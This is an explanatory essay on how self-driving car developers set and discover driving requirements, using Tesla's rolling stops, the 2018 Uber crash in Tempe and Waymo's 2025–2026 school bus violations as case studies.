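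Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. The company asked NHTSA for more time, saying that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to review by hand. NHTSA moved the deadline for some answers to 23 February and then granted further partial extensions, the last on 20 March, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned the investigation but reported no outcome, and no recall or closing decision from it was publicly known by the end of the year.

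*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's data confirmed that a driver assistance system was engaged, but it is not clear from the report whether it was FSD or Autopilot. Tesla's basic Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but is not designed to stop at stop signs. If the driver was using Autopilot, the crash would be weak evidence about what FSD learned from human driving.

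Drivers also commonly speed. In October 2026, NHTSA began to consider a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes among about 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA has not decided whether to investigate, and the petition does not establish whether the cars learned to speed from human drivers or follow a setting that somebody chose.

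### Common but incorrect, rare but correct

In 2024, Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the chief executive and chief technology officer of Mobileye, used the rolling stop to make a general objection to end-to-end models. Training on human driving, they argue, favours common but incorrect behaviour over rare but correct behaviour. To prevent this, developers have to select data or design rewards. End-to-end models were meant to replace hand-written rules, but in their view this only moves the rules from the car's software to the preparation of its training.

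Mobileye has a commercial interest in this argument. It sells driving systems that combine separately built components with written safety rules, including a formula for safe distances, and it competes with companies that rely on end-to-end models. The toy example still supports the first part of the objection, because the lawful model scores 20 times worse. The second part is also largely right, since a filter that discards rolling stops contains a definition of stopping.

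Mobileye's design does not necessarily stop more reliably. A written rule applies at every stop sign the car detects, but a trained component has to detect the sign. A model trained on well-selected data may stop just as often. A tester could compare the two designs by recording the share of stop signs at which each car's speed reaches zero before the line.

Developers of end-to-end models also reply that imitation is only the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model drives in a simulator and receives points for what happens, and an algorithm adjusts it to earn more points. The model no longer has to match what most drivers do. Suppose it loses one point for each second of delay and P points for rolling through a stop sign, and a full stop takes 3 seconds longer than a roll. The model then scores higher by rolling if P is 2 and by stopping if P is 10. People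 have to choose P, and the simulator has to check the car's speed at the stop line, so this method also depends on a written requirement.

In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on driving software, described how the company trains its model by reinforcement learning in a neural-network simulator. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) describes version 15, current in late 2026, as steered by an end-to-end driving model. The most direct evidence on Mobileye's objection would be how often that version stops fully at stop signs.

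Published research shows that further training can make a model safer, but mostly by measures other than obedience to signs. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of human driving with rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Failures in the hardest scenarios fell by over 38%. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained an end-to-end model in simulated copies of real streets, and its collision rate was a third of that of models trained only by imitation. Its reward penalised collisions and departures from the human driver's path. Neither paper rewarded stopping at a sign, so a model could roll through an empty junction and still receive the full reward.

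*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to supporting the case for rewarding rule-following. It trained the driver without human recordings. The simulated car earned points for the share of its route it completed, and lost points or had the drive ended for infractions. After 300 million training samples, it scored 64 out of 100 on a demanding benchmark in the Carla simulator, which was well above earlier systems with more complicated rewards but still far from perfect. The model also received an exact map-like view of its surroundings, so the result doesn't show that a car with cameras would recognise the signs.

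### Mining a rule from recorded drives

Since every method so far needs a written rule, engineers might try to extract one from the recordings. Specification mining searches records of a system's behaviour for rules that the system follows. Ammons, Bodík and Larus introduced the term for software in *Mining Specifications* (2002). They assumed that a working program has been debugged well enough for its frequent patterns to indicate correct behaviour. That assumption is false for drivers at a stop sign, because they often do not stop.

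One common method starts with a rule that has a blank in it, such as:

whenever the car crosses a stop line, its speed is at most x

The program then finds the smallest x that fits the recordings. For the 100 drivers, it returns x = 3 metres per second. If an engineer told it to ignore the fastest 5% as outliers, x would stay at 3, because 95 drivers crossed at that speed. To get x = 0, the program would have to ignore all 95. Nothing in the speeds justifies this, and a search for unusual behaviour would flag the five drivers who obeyed the law.

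Whoever wrote the rule with the blank chose speed at the line because they already knew it matters. If the rule had been about distance from the kerb, the program would have returned a distance that fits the drives equally well but has nothing to do with stopping.

Mining is more useful for finding out what a system does than what it should do. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) applies it to simulated control systems. The program proposes the tightest rule that fits the runs so far, then searches for a run that breaks it. If it finds one, it adds that run and proposes a new rule, repeating this until it finds no more. An engineer can then read the final rule and object to it. If mining a driving model returns x = 3, the engineer can see that the car rolls through stop signs. If one version returns 0.1 and the next returns 1.2, retraining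 has changed how the car behaves at stop signs, which the average score might not reveal.

The program can learn more if each drive is marked right or wrong. If a police officer marks the 95 rolling drives as wrong and the five stops as right, the program can look for a speed limit x that separates them. But every x from 0 up to just below 3 metres per second separates them equally well. If the program picks the midpoint, a car that rolls at 1 metre per second passes. The officer would also have to judge drives at 0.2, 0.5 and 1 metre per second, or state that the speed must be zero.

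### Asking people which drive is better

In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues at Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, published a dataset of human judgements about whole drives. It contains 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it. Annotators said which they preferred from pairs of drives through the same scenario.

This separates what people approve of from what they usually do. A driver who always squeezes past cyclists may still prefer the drive that leaves cyclists more room. The researchers also scored each drive by how badly it broke each of 14 expert-written rules, and tested whether those scores predicted the annotators' choices.

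The study compared several trained models with a rulebook, a set of written rules ranked by priority and drafted without reference to the dataset. The 14 scores were enough for high accuracy. The rulebook was somewhat less accurate but easy to read. Where it disagreed with the annotators, an engineer could look up which rule had decided the comparison. The disagreements also pointed to possible new rules and changes to existing ones.

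Comparisons like these are a limited source of requirements. Annotators who roll through stop signs themselves may accept a drive that does the same, or even prefer it because it is smoother. If 70% of them prefer the rolling stop, a model trained on their answers learns to score it higher. Preferences also do not set a minimum standard, because the better of two drives may still be unacceptable. And 92 scenarios are few compared with the situations a car encounters in a month, so the agreement between rules and annotators may not hold outside them.

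### When a good driver breaks the written rule

Using the traffic code as the standard, instead of what most drivers do, would not solve the problem either. Suppose a car has broken down in a narrow street with a solid line down the middle. A driver behind it who never crosses the line has to wait for the tow truck. Most drivers wait for a gap, cross the line, pass the car and return to their lane, and other road users expect them to.

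Some traffic codes include exceptions. Britain's *Highway Code* lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is necessary and the road is clear. The exception makes the rule more sensible but less precise, because a tester has to decide what "necessary" and "clear" mean. Elluswamy defends learning from human drivers with a similar example, in which a car must either drive through a large puddle or move briefly into the oncoming lane. He argues that such trade-offs are hard to write down and that human driving already contains them.

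Human drivers therefore set a good example at the broken-down car and a bad one at the stop sign. A popular benchmark for driving models shows how hard it is to treat both correctly with one rule. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) scores models on collisions, traffic lights, driving direction and other measures, but cancels a penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule. This way, models are not penalized for passing a broken-down car. If the benchmark scored stop signs in the same way, it would cancel the penalty for rolling through at 95 of the 100 junctions.

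Rulebooks handle the conflict by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, introduced them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A drive scores zero on each rule it obeys, and higher the worse it violates a rule. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Some rules may have no order between them. If every rule has its own rank, the better drive is the one with the lower score on the highest-ranked rule where the two differ.

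An invented rulebook for the blocked street could look like this, with the most important rule at the top:

| Rule and measure of violation | Wait for the tow truck | Wait for a gap, then cross | Cross in front of an oncoming car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave safe clearance (metres short) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Do not stay blocked for over 20 seconds (seconds over) | 280 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay off the solid line (metres driven across it) | 0 | 30 | 30 |

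Waiting for a gap ranks above crossing at once because of the clearance rule, and above waiting for the tow truck because of the time limit. If the engineers swapped the lower two rules, the car would wait for the tow truck. The order of the rules is explicit, so a reviewer can dispute it without knowing anything about neural networks.

The same rulebook fails when the vehicle ahead is waiting at a red light. After 20 seconds, the time limit overrides the rule against crossing the solid line, and the self-driving car pulls out to overtake the queue. A longer limit would help at most lights but leave the car stuck for longer behind a breakdown. The engineers could restrict the time limit to broken-down vehicles, but the car would then have to tell them from waiting ones, and a delivery van with its hazard lights on may be either.

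## Finding missing requirements by driving

An engineer can find the fault in that rulebook at a desk, because everyone has seen cars queue at a red light. Other missing requirements concern things that nobody on the team has seen or thought of. Developers send cars onto public roads partly to find these gaps, a process called requirements discovery. Testing, by contrast, checks whether the car meets the requirements the team already has.

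### What road driving is meant to find

*Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (2019) describes the process and lists five kinds of defect that a safety framework has to deal with. Koopman, Hierons, Khastgir and ten others wrote the report for Five AI, a British developer of self-driving cars. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of defect | Meaning | Example |
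|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The requirements ask for the wrong thing, leave something out, or misdescribe the operational design domain | No requirement mentions floods |
| Design | The design does not meet a requirement, or does not cope when the car leaves its domain | The camera's range is too short for the top speed |
| Implementation | The finished system departs from its design | A programmer enters feet instead of metres |
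| Verification plan | The tests skip situations that the requirements cover, or fail to reveal that the car misreads its surroundings | Every test takes place in daylight |
| Safety or reliability | A bad input or internal fault causes unsafe behaviour, or outside forces push the car out of its domain | Mud covers a lens and the car drives on |

The main purpose of road driving is to find gaps in the requirements. Koopman and colleagues argue that some gaps will always remain, because no record contains every combination of road, weather, object and behaviour, and the world keeps changing.

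During test drives, testers should look for new hazards, vandalised road markings, signs put up for a single event, lighting that makes a sensor fail, and map data that looks right but is misleading. They should also record local driving habits, including the ways drivers break the rules, and how these vary with the season and time of day. Self-driving cars change the traffic around them. For example, people may cut in front of one because they expect it to give way, and recordings from ordinary cars can't show this.

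When driving reveals something the team missed, the team should change the written requirements, make the simulator more realistic, add test cases, or do several of these. In one harmless case, kangaroos confused Volvo's system for detecting large animals, the company's technical manager in Australia told the broadcaster ABC in 2017. The system judged distance using the ground as a reference, so a kangaroo in mid-hop seemed farther away than it was, then closer when it landed.

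All three changes make sense here. A new requirement could be that the system must judge an animal's distance to within 10%, whether or not its feet are on the ground. The simulator would need animals that hop, and the new test cases would include hops of different heights at different distances.

### A missing requirement or a failed one

Koopman and colleagues distinguish discovering a new requirement from failing to meet an existing one. The same behaviour can be either, depending on what requirements the team had written. If Volvo had required its system to detect "moose, deer and reindeer", the kangaroo revealed a missing requirement. If it had required detection of "any animal over 30 kg", the system failed that requirement, and the verification plan was probably defective too, since no test had caught the problem.

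After a failure, engineers repair the system and leave the requirement unchanged. If they find a gap in the requirements, they also have to write the missing requirement and test every future version against it. Otherwise, a later version could lose the new ability and still pass every test.

They also have to check that the new requirement is right. Any test drive would show local drivers rolling through stop signs, and a team that turned every local habit into a requirement would repeat Tesla's mistake.

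Engineers can easily overlook the distinction with a trained component, because they can respond to either problem by collecting similar images and retraining. Koopman and Wagner (2018), in *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation*, suggest adding points inside the system where testers can see whether it passes a test for the right reason. In the kangaroo test, such a point could show the estimated distance in every image. A car that stopped in time only because it mistook the kangaroo for a cyclist would then fail.

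### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona was driving itself through Tempe on the evening of 18 March 2018, at about 44 mph (20 metres per second) and with a safety driver behind the wheel. The 49-year-old woman was pushing her bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contains a timeline of how the system classified her and where it expected her to go:

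| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
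| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in time, but the system predicted her path incorrectly. It based its predictions on an object's earlier positions and a typical goal for the object's class, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Whenever her classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never recognized that she was walking steadily across the road.

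The requirements did not cover pedestrians who cross the road outside a crossing. The NTSB found that the system's design did not consider jaywalking, and the system did not assign pedestrians outside crossings the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict from a person's movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

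A requirement about jaywalking pedestrians alone might therefore not have saved her, because it would not have applied to an object labelled "bicycle". The system also needed to keep tracking anything that moved towards the car's path, whatever its label. Using "obstacle" instead of "pedestrian" has a similar advantage in Salay and Czarnecki's example.

Test driving had already revealed the hazard. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained its drivers for such encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies. But the company had not turned this knowledge into a requirement for the software.

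### Other failures in the same crash

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, so that it could check for a false alarm or the safety driver could take over. If the car could not then avoid the collision within its braking limits, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently instead of braking as hard as those limits allowed. The car behaved as designed and reported no sensor or system failures. In Five AI's terms, this looks like a requirements defect, but one where people had specified the wrong behaviour, as with Tesla's rolling stop, rather than left a gap.

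Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough. The design also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared per second. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had started braking at once within that limit, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 mph. With Uber's later limit of 20, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

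Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency brake whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other and the car had no way to prioritise conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency brake prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

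The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Uber had stopped putting a second person in its test cars about five months earlier, and it rarely checked the videos of its drivers.

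The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's poor supervision of its drivers, the woman's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

After the crash, Uber made jaywalking a possible goal for pedestrians, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation doesn't show which change mattered most, because the new software also classified her correctly.

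### When discovery can stop

The standard ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four groups by whether the team knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups, known and unknown. Test driving can turn an unknown hazardous scenario into a known one, and engineers can then try to make it safe.

A Chinese survey, *自动驾驶汽车的新兴安全挑战* ("Emerging safety challenges of self-driving cars"), explains that such hazards need both a triggering condition and a weakness in the system. In Tempe, the trigger was a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, and one of the weaknesses was that the system discarded her earlier positions.

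ISO (2022) has one clause on evaluating the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios and another on what to do once the system is in operation. The standard therefore allows for the possibility that a team has missed some hazardous scenarios before release, but the team still has to decide when it has found enough.

One measure is how often surprises occur. *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) argues that if surprises come up every hour in testing, they will probably come up about as often just after release. The measure works only if the team also records harmless surprises.

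A team might expect the rate to fall as it fixes what it finds. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, shows why it may not. In both of his examples, an unsafe surprise occurs once every million miles and the team drives a billion test miles, but the number of different kinds of surprise varies:

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
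| Surprises during testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds found | practically all | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind found | hardly any surprises left | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 kinds of rare event, a billion miles of testing and about 1,000 successful fixes reduce the total rate by only 1%. Statisticians call this distribution heavy-tailed because the many rare events add up to a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that driving, failing and fixing may never make a car safe enough under these conditions. The car would also need to detect unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them.

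Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail" when he describes the real world. His example also assumes that each fix helps with only one kind of surprise, but training a detector on kangaroos may also help it with wallabies. Even if every fix removed ten kinds of surprise, the 1,000 fixes would remove only about 10% of the total.

### Estimating what is still unseen

A team can estimate how much it hasn't seen by looking at repeats. If most surprises are of kinds it has met before, few new kinds are likely to turn up. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and his wartime colleague Alan Turing, turns this into a number. In the notation of Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, slightly simplified, it is

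m = n₁ / n

where n is the number of surprises so far, n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, and m is the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 400 surprises, and 120 of them were of a kind seen only once. The estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 120 / 400, or 30%.

This works because we can compare each surprise with the other 399. If none of them is of the same kind, the surprise would have been new to a team that had seen only those 399. This is true of 120 of the 400 surprises.

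Suppose also that the fleet drove 2 million miles, so it met a surprise every 5,000 miles. It can then expect a new kind of surprise about every 16,700 miles. Even if the engineers fixed every known kind perfectly, they would reduce the rate of surprises by only about 70%.

The estimate can also distinguish between Koopman's two examples before the team has driven a billion miles. After 100 million miles, the team would have met about 100 surprises in either case. If there are 100 possible kinds, about 37 of them would have occurred exactly once, so the estimate would be 37%. If there are 100,000 kinds, almost every surprise would be the only one of its kind, so the estimate would be close to 100%.

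The formula assumes that surprises are independent draws from one fixed distribution. But the distribution changes when a new type of scooter appears or the cars move to another city. Retraining also changes it, because it changes which situations the system handles badly. And if 50 cars pass the same burst water main in one afternoon, their reports are not independent.

The team also has to agree on what counts as one kind of surprise. If it files every animal under "animal", many surprises are no longer unique and the estimate falls. If it records each surprise with its street, weather and time of day, all 400 become unique and the estimate rises to 100%. The team should therefore fix its categories before counting, just as it should fix a pass mark before a test.

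The estimate doesn't show how dangerous the new surprises will be. If one in 1,000 of them seriously injures someone, a new kind every 16,700 miles means one serious injury every 16.7 million miles. Koopman and colleagues put Britain's 2016 rate of reported serious injuries at one per 12.6 million miles. New surprises alone would then cause about three quarters as many serious injuries per mile as all causes did on British roads.

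### Research on how much data is enough

The simplest way to decide how much test driving is enough is to set a distance. Koopman assumes one critical accident per 100 million miles and would test for three to ten times that distance, up to a billion miles. A billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world, but driving them all on the same motorway would miss most surprises.

*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead measures how well a set of test scenarios matches the conditions in which the car will drive, using categories such as weather, road type and time of day. Because nobody knows the real proportions exactly, the result is a range. For example, if 10% of the scenarios contain rain and the real share is somewhere between 15% and 25%, the share of rain in the test set is 5 to 15 percentage points too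 low.

This comparison covers only the categories somebody listed, as does the agreed test data that Kuwajima and colleagues propose. A perfectly representative test set would also contain very few rare dangers. Koopman and colleagues want test scenarios chosen by risk, meaning possible harm as well as frequency, so a good test set may be deliberately unrepresentative.

Researchers also fit probability curves to recorded quantities, such as how hard the car in front brakes, and check whether more recordings still change the curves. Once the curves stop changing, they probably have enough data on that quantity, but they don't know whether there are situations they have never recorded.

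In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that adding data and computing power eliminates errors in rare, dangerous situations too slowly. They propose separating finding failures from fixing them, and describe Meteor, a tool that Mobileye built for this purpose. Mobileye is arguing for its own method, but the argument is consistent with Koopman's arithmetic. In his example with 100,000 kinds, ten times as much driving would still find only about 10% of them.

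In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman doubts that developers will solve this problem in the foreseeable future. He counts anything missing or too rare in the training data as an edge case, even if it is common on the road. One early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain or construction sites. Other edge cases are rare on the road too, such as the stop signs he has seen at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to crossing jets.

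Koopman therefore asks whether developers can find enough cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. He thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. In the meantime, robotaxi companies have remote workers who help when a car has low confidence. This covers some situations that no requirement addresses, but only if the car detects that it needs help, and Koopman warns that trained models tend to be overconfident in these situations.

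### Who bears the risk of discovery

Finding missing requirements by driving on public roads exposes people to hazards that the developer doesn't yet understand. The woman in Tempe had not agreed to take part in a test. Developers can cite several ways to reduce this risk.

One way to make road testing safer is to have a safety driver, but the NTSB cites research showing that people become less likely to notice a machine's failures as those failures become rarer. Safety drivers therefore become less reliable as the system improves and the remaining surprises take more miles to find. Even an attentive driver may not have time to react, as in Koopman's example of a test car that suddenly turns left into oncoming traffic.

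When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and used a camera that raised an alarm if the driver looked away. It also limited the tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. These measures made the tests safer, but engineers will find few missing requirements by driving such a short loop.

Another option is silent running, in which a person drives while the software receives the sensor data and records what it would have done. The software can't cause a crash because it doesn't control the car. Engineers can check its predictions against what happened next. On the route in Tempe, they could have looked for people who crossed the road after the software predicted they would stay still.

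Silent running can't show how other people would have reacted to the software's choices. When the software's choice differs from the driver's, the driver may be wrong, as often happens at stop signs.

Simulation puts nobody at risk, but Koopman points out that it tests only what somebody has thought of. In one of Koopman's examples, a person rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, and the car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and then go. In another, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a pole, and the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. A simulator can produce both scenes by combining familiar things in new ways, but testers can't judge whether the car passed unless someone has decided what it should do and written that down as a requirement.

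Repeating the same simulations after each fix also becomes less useful over time. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) cite the "pesticide paradox", the idea that a system that passes a set of tests is free only of the faults those tests can find.

Hazard analysis can find some gaps before anyone drives. Koopman and colleagues recommend Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts take each control action, such as braking, and ask what happens if the system omits it, performs it when it shouldn't, gets the timing wrong, or ends it too soon. They then look for possible causes. If analysts had asked why Uber's car might fail to brake for someone crossing its path, jaywalking would have been an obvious case to consider, and they might have noticed that the system discarded earlier positions. The analysis would have taken far less work than 50,000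 test drives, but it still depends on what the analysts can imagine.

If companies shared the hazards they found, fewer of them would have to discover the same hazard on the road. Koopman and colleagues propose that companies submit scenarios to a British certification authority, which would have independent test centres use them on other companies' cars. The scenarios could stay secret, so a company whose car failed might learn only that it had a problem with a cyclist. Because the company couldn't train the car on that particular scene, it would have to improve how the car deals with cyclists in general. But companies may be reluctant to share hazards, because discovering them is expensive and gives a company an advantage over its competitors.

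None of these methods prevents a team from adding examples without writing a requirement. After Tempe, Uber could have added thousands of images of people pushing bicycles and retrained its detector. The average score might have improved, but nobody could have checked whether the car was supposed to expect people to cross anywhere. A team could avoid this by requiring that, before engineers add examples in response to a surprise, they write down what the car must do. Retraining may still fail to produce that behaviour. Koopman gives Waymo's difficulty with school buses as an example.

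## School buses: a known rule that a software fix did not secure

The law already requires cars to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, so developers didn't need driving data to discover this requirement. When an American school bus makes such a stop, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, called the stop arm, from its left side. Every US state requires cars in both directions to stop for it on a two-lane road without a median, according to Blad (2026) in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. A driverless car that passes such a bus has therefore failed to meet a known requirement.

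Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless Level 4 taxis in several American cities. In 2025, school districts in Atlanta and Austin began recording Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Waymo changed its software, but the violations continued.

### Incidents in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the road past the bus's left side. The US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October and describes the manoeuvre in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo replied that the bus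 was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

NHTSA knew of only this one incident, but it thought earlier ones were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The school districts soon confirmed this. Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases since May, the latest on 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's school district reviewed video from its bus cameras after hearing about Atlanta. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, a district police officer explained in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

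The Austin videos showed 19 violations, which Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates between 19 August and 14 November. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers put the rate at 1.5 a week. In one case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

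### The cause Waymo found

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on 10 December. Its software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

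Two sensible requirements conflicted, as in the rulebook for the blocked street. A car should not obstruct a bus, and it should stay still while a school bus has its signals on. The fix gave priority to staying still. Earlier versions of the software also had the features that avoid blocking, but those features had not caused this behaviour, so the case also fits the label "Change Anything Change Everything". Testing every release with a bus that keeps its lights on might have caught the fault in August.

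The public record doesn't show whether the behaviour was learned or programmed. Waymo did not say in the recall report whether it had trained the prediction method on data, or whether it corrected the method by retraining or by writing a rule. The case therefore can't show that retraining in particular failed.

Waymo's explanation also doesn't cover every incident. Any violation before 20 August must have had another cause, and Atlanta's count starts in May. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, while the two districts had recorded 25 violations by then. Some of the other violations may have had the same cause but not led to a citation. But if several faults can make a car pass a school bus, correcting one won't prevent every violation.

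### The fix and the recall

On 30 October, Waymo decided to release the fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November, it wrote to the Austin district that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November that five violations had occurred since that letter, and demanded that Waymo stop driving while children travel to and from school. The last of the five occurred three days before installation was complete, so they don't show that the fix failed once every affected car had it.

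In an email on 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a suitable fix and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall on 2 December, and Axios reported it three days later (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so it did not add a second fix.

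By then, a Waymo car had committed another violation. On 1 December, two weeks after the installation was complete, it passed an Austin school bus that had been stopped with its red lights on for nearly a minute. A district official described video of the incident in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven school buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours there, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Lung and Carlson's *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* quotes Waymo as saying the purpose was "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said two or three more violations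 followed. In one, on 19 December, a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

The districts' published totals rose as follows:

| Date of count | Austin | Atlanta | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | | Austin ISD |
| Early December 2025 | | 6 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | | School Transportation News |
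| 29 January 2026 | 23 | 9 | Blad |

The two January figures for Austin differ by one. If the higher one is right, Austin had five violations in the eight weeks after the fix. If three of those weeks were school holidays, the old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced an average of 7.5 violations in the other five. Even if the fix had not changed that rate, there would be five or fewer violations about 24% of the time. The fix may have reduced the rate, but these numbers are too small to show it.

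### The remote worker's wrong answer

One of the five violations had a different kind of cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by accident investigators at the NTSB, describes what happened next.

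Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, the Waymo car and five ordinary passenger cars passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

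The software had done much of what the law requires. It stopped the car and asked for help, and it moved the car only after receiving a wrong answer. Changing how the software prioritizes waiting over clearing the way would not prevent this error.

A test of the driving software alone wouldn't reveal it either, because engineers have to substitute something for the worker's answer. The car waits and passes if they supply the correct answer, and it probably also waits if they supply none. To cover what happened in Austin, they have to test the car together with the worker, the pictures on the worker's screen, and the wording of the question. That wording combines two questions, so a "No" could mean the vehicle was not a school bus or its signals were off. The NTSB has not yet explained why the worker gave that answer.

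Even rare mistakes matter at Waymo's scale. If cars asked for help at 5% of stopped school buses, and workers wrongly allowed them to proceed in 1% of those cases, worker mistakes would cause the cars to pass one stopped bus in 2,000. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, so these hypothetical rates would produce at least one violation a week.

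NHTSA had already asked Waymo in December 2025 for the criteria by which the car or a remote worker decides that the car may proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). One possible criterion is that a remote worker's answer can never override flashing red lights that the car has detected. The car would then sometimes stay stuck after a false detection until someone found another way to release it.

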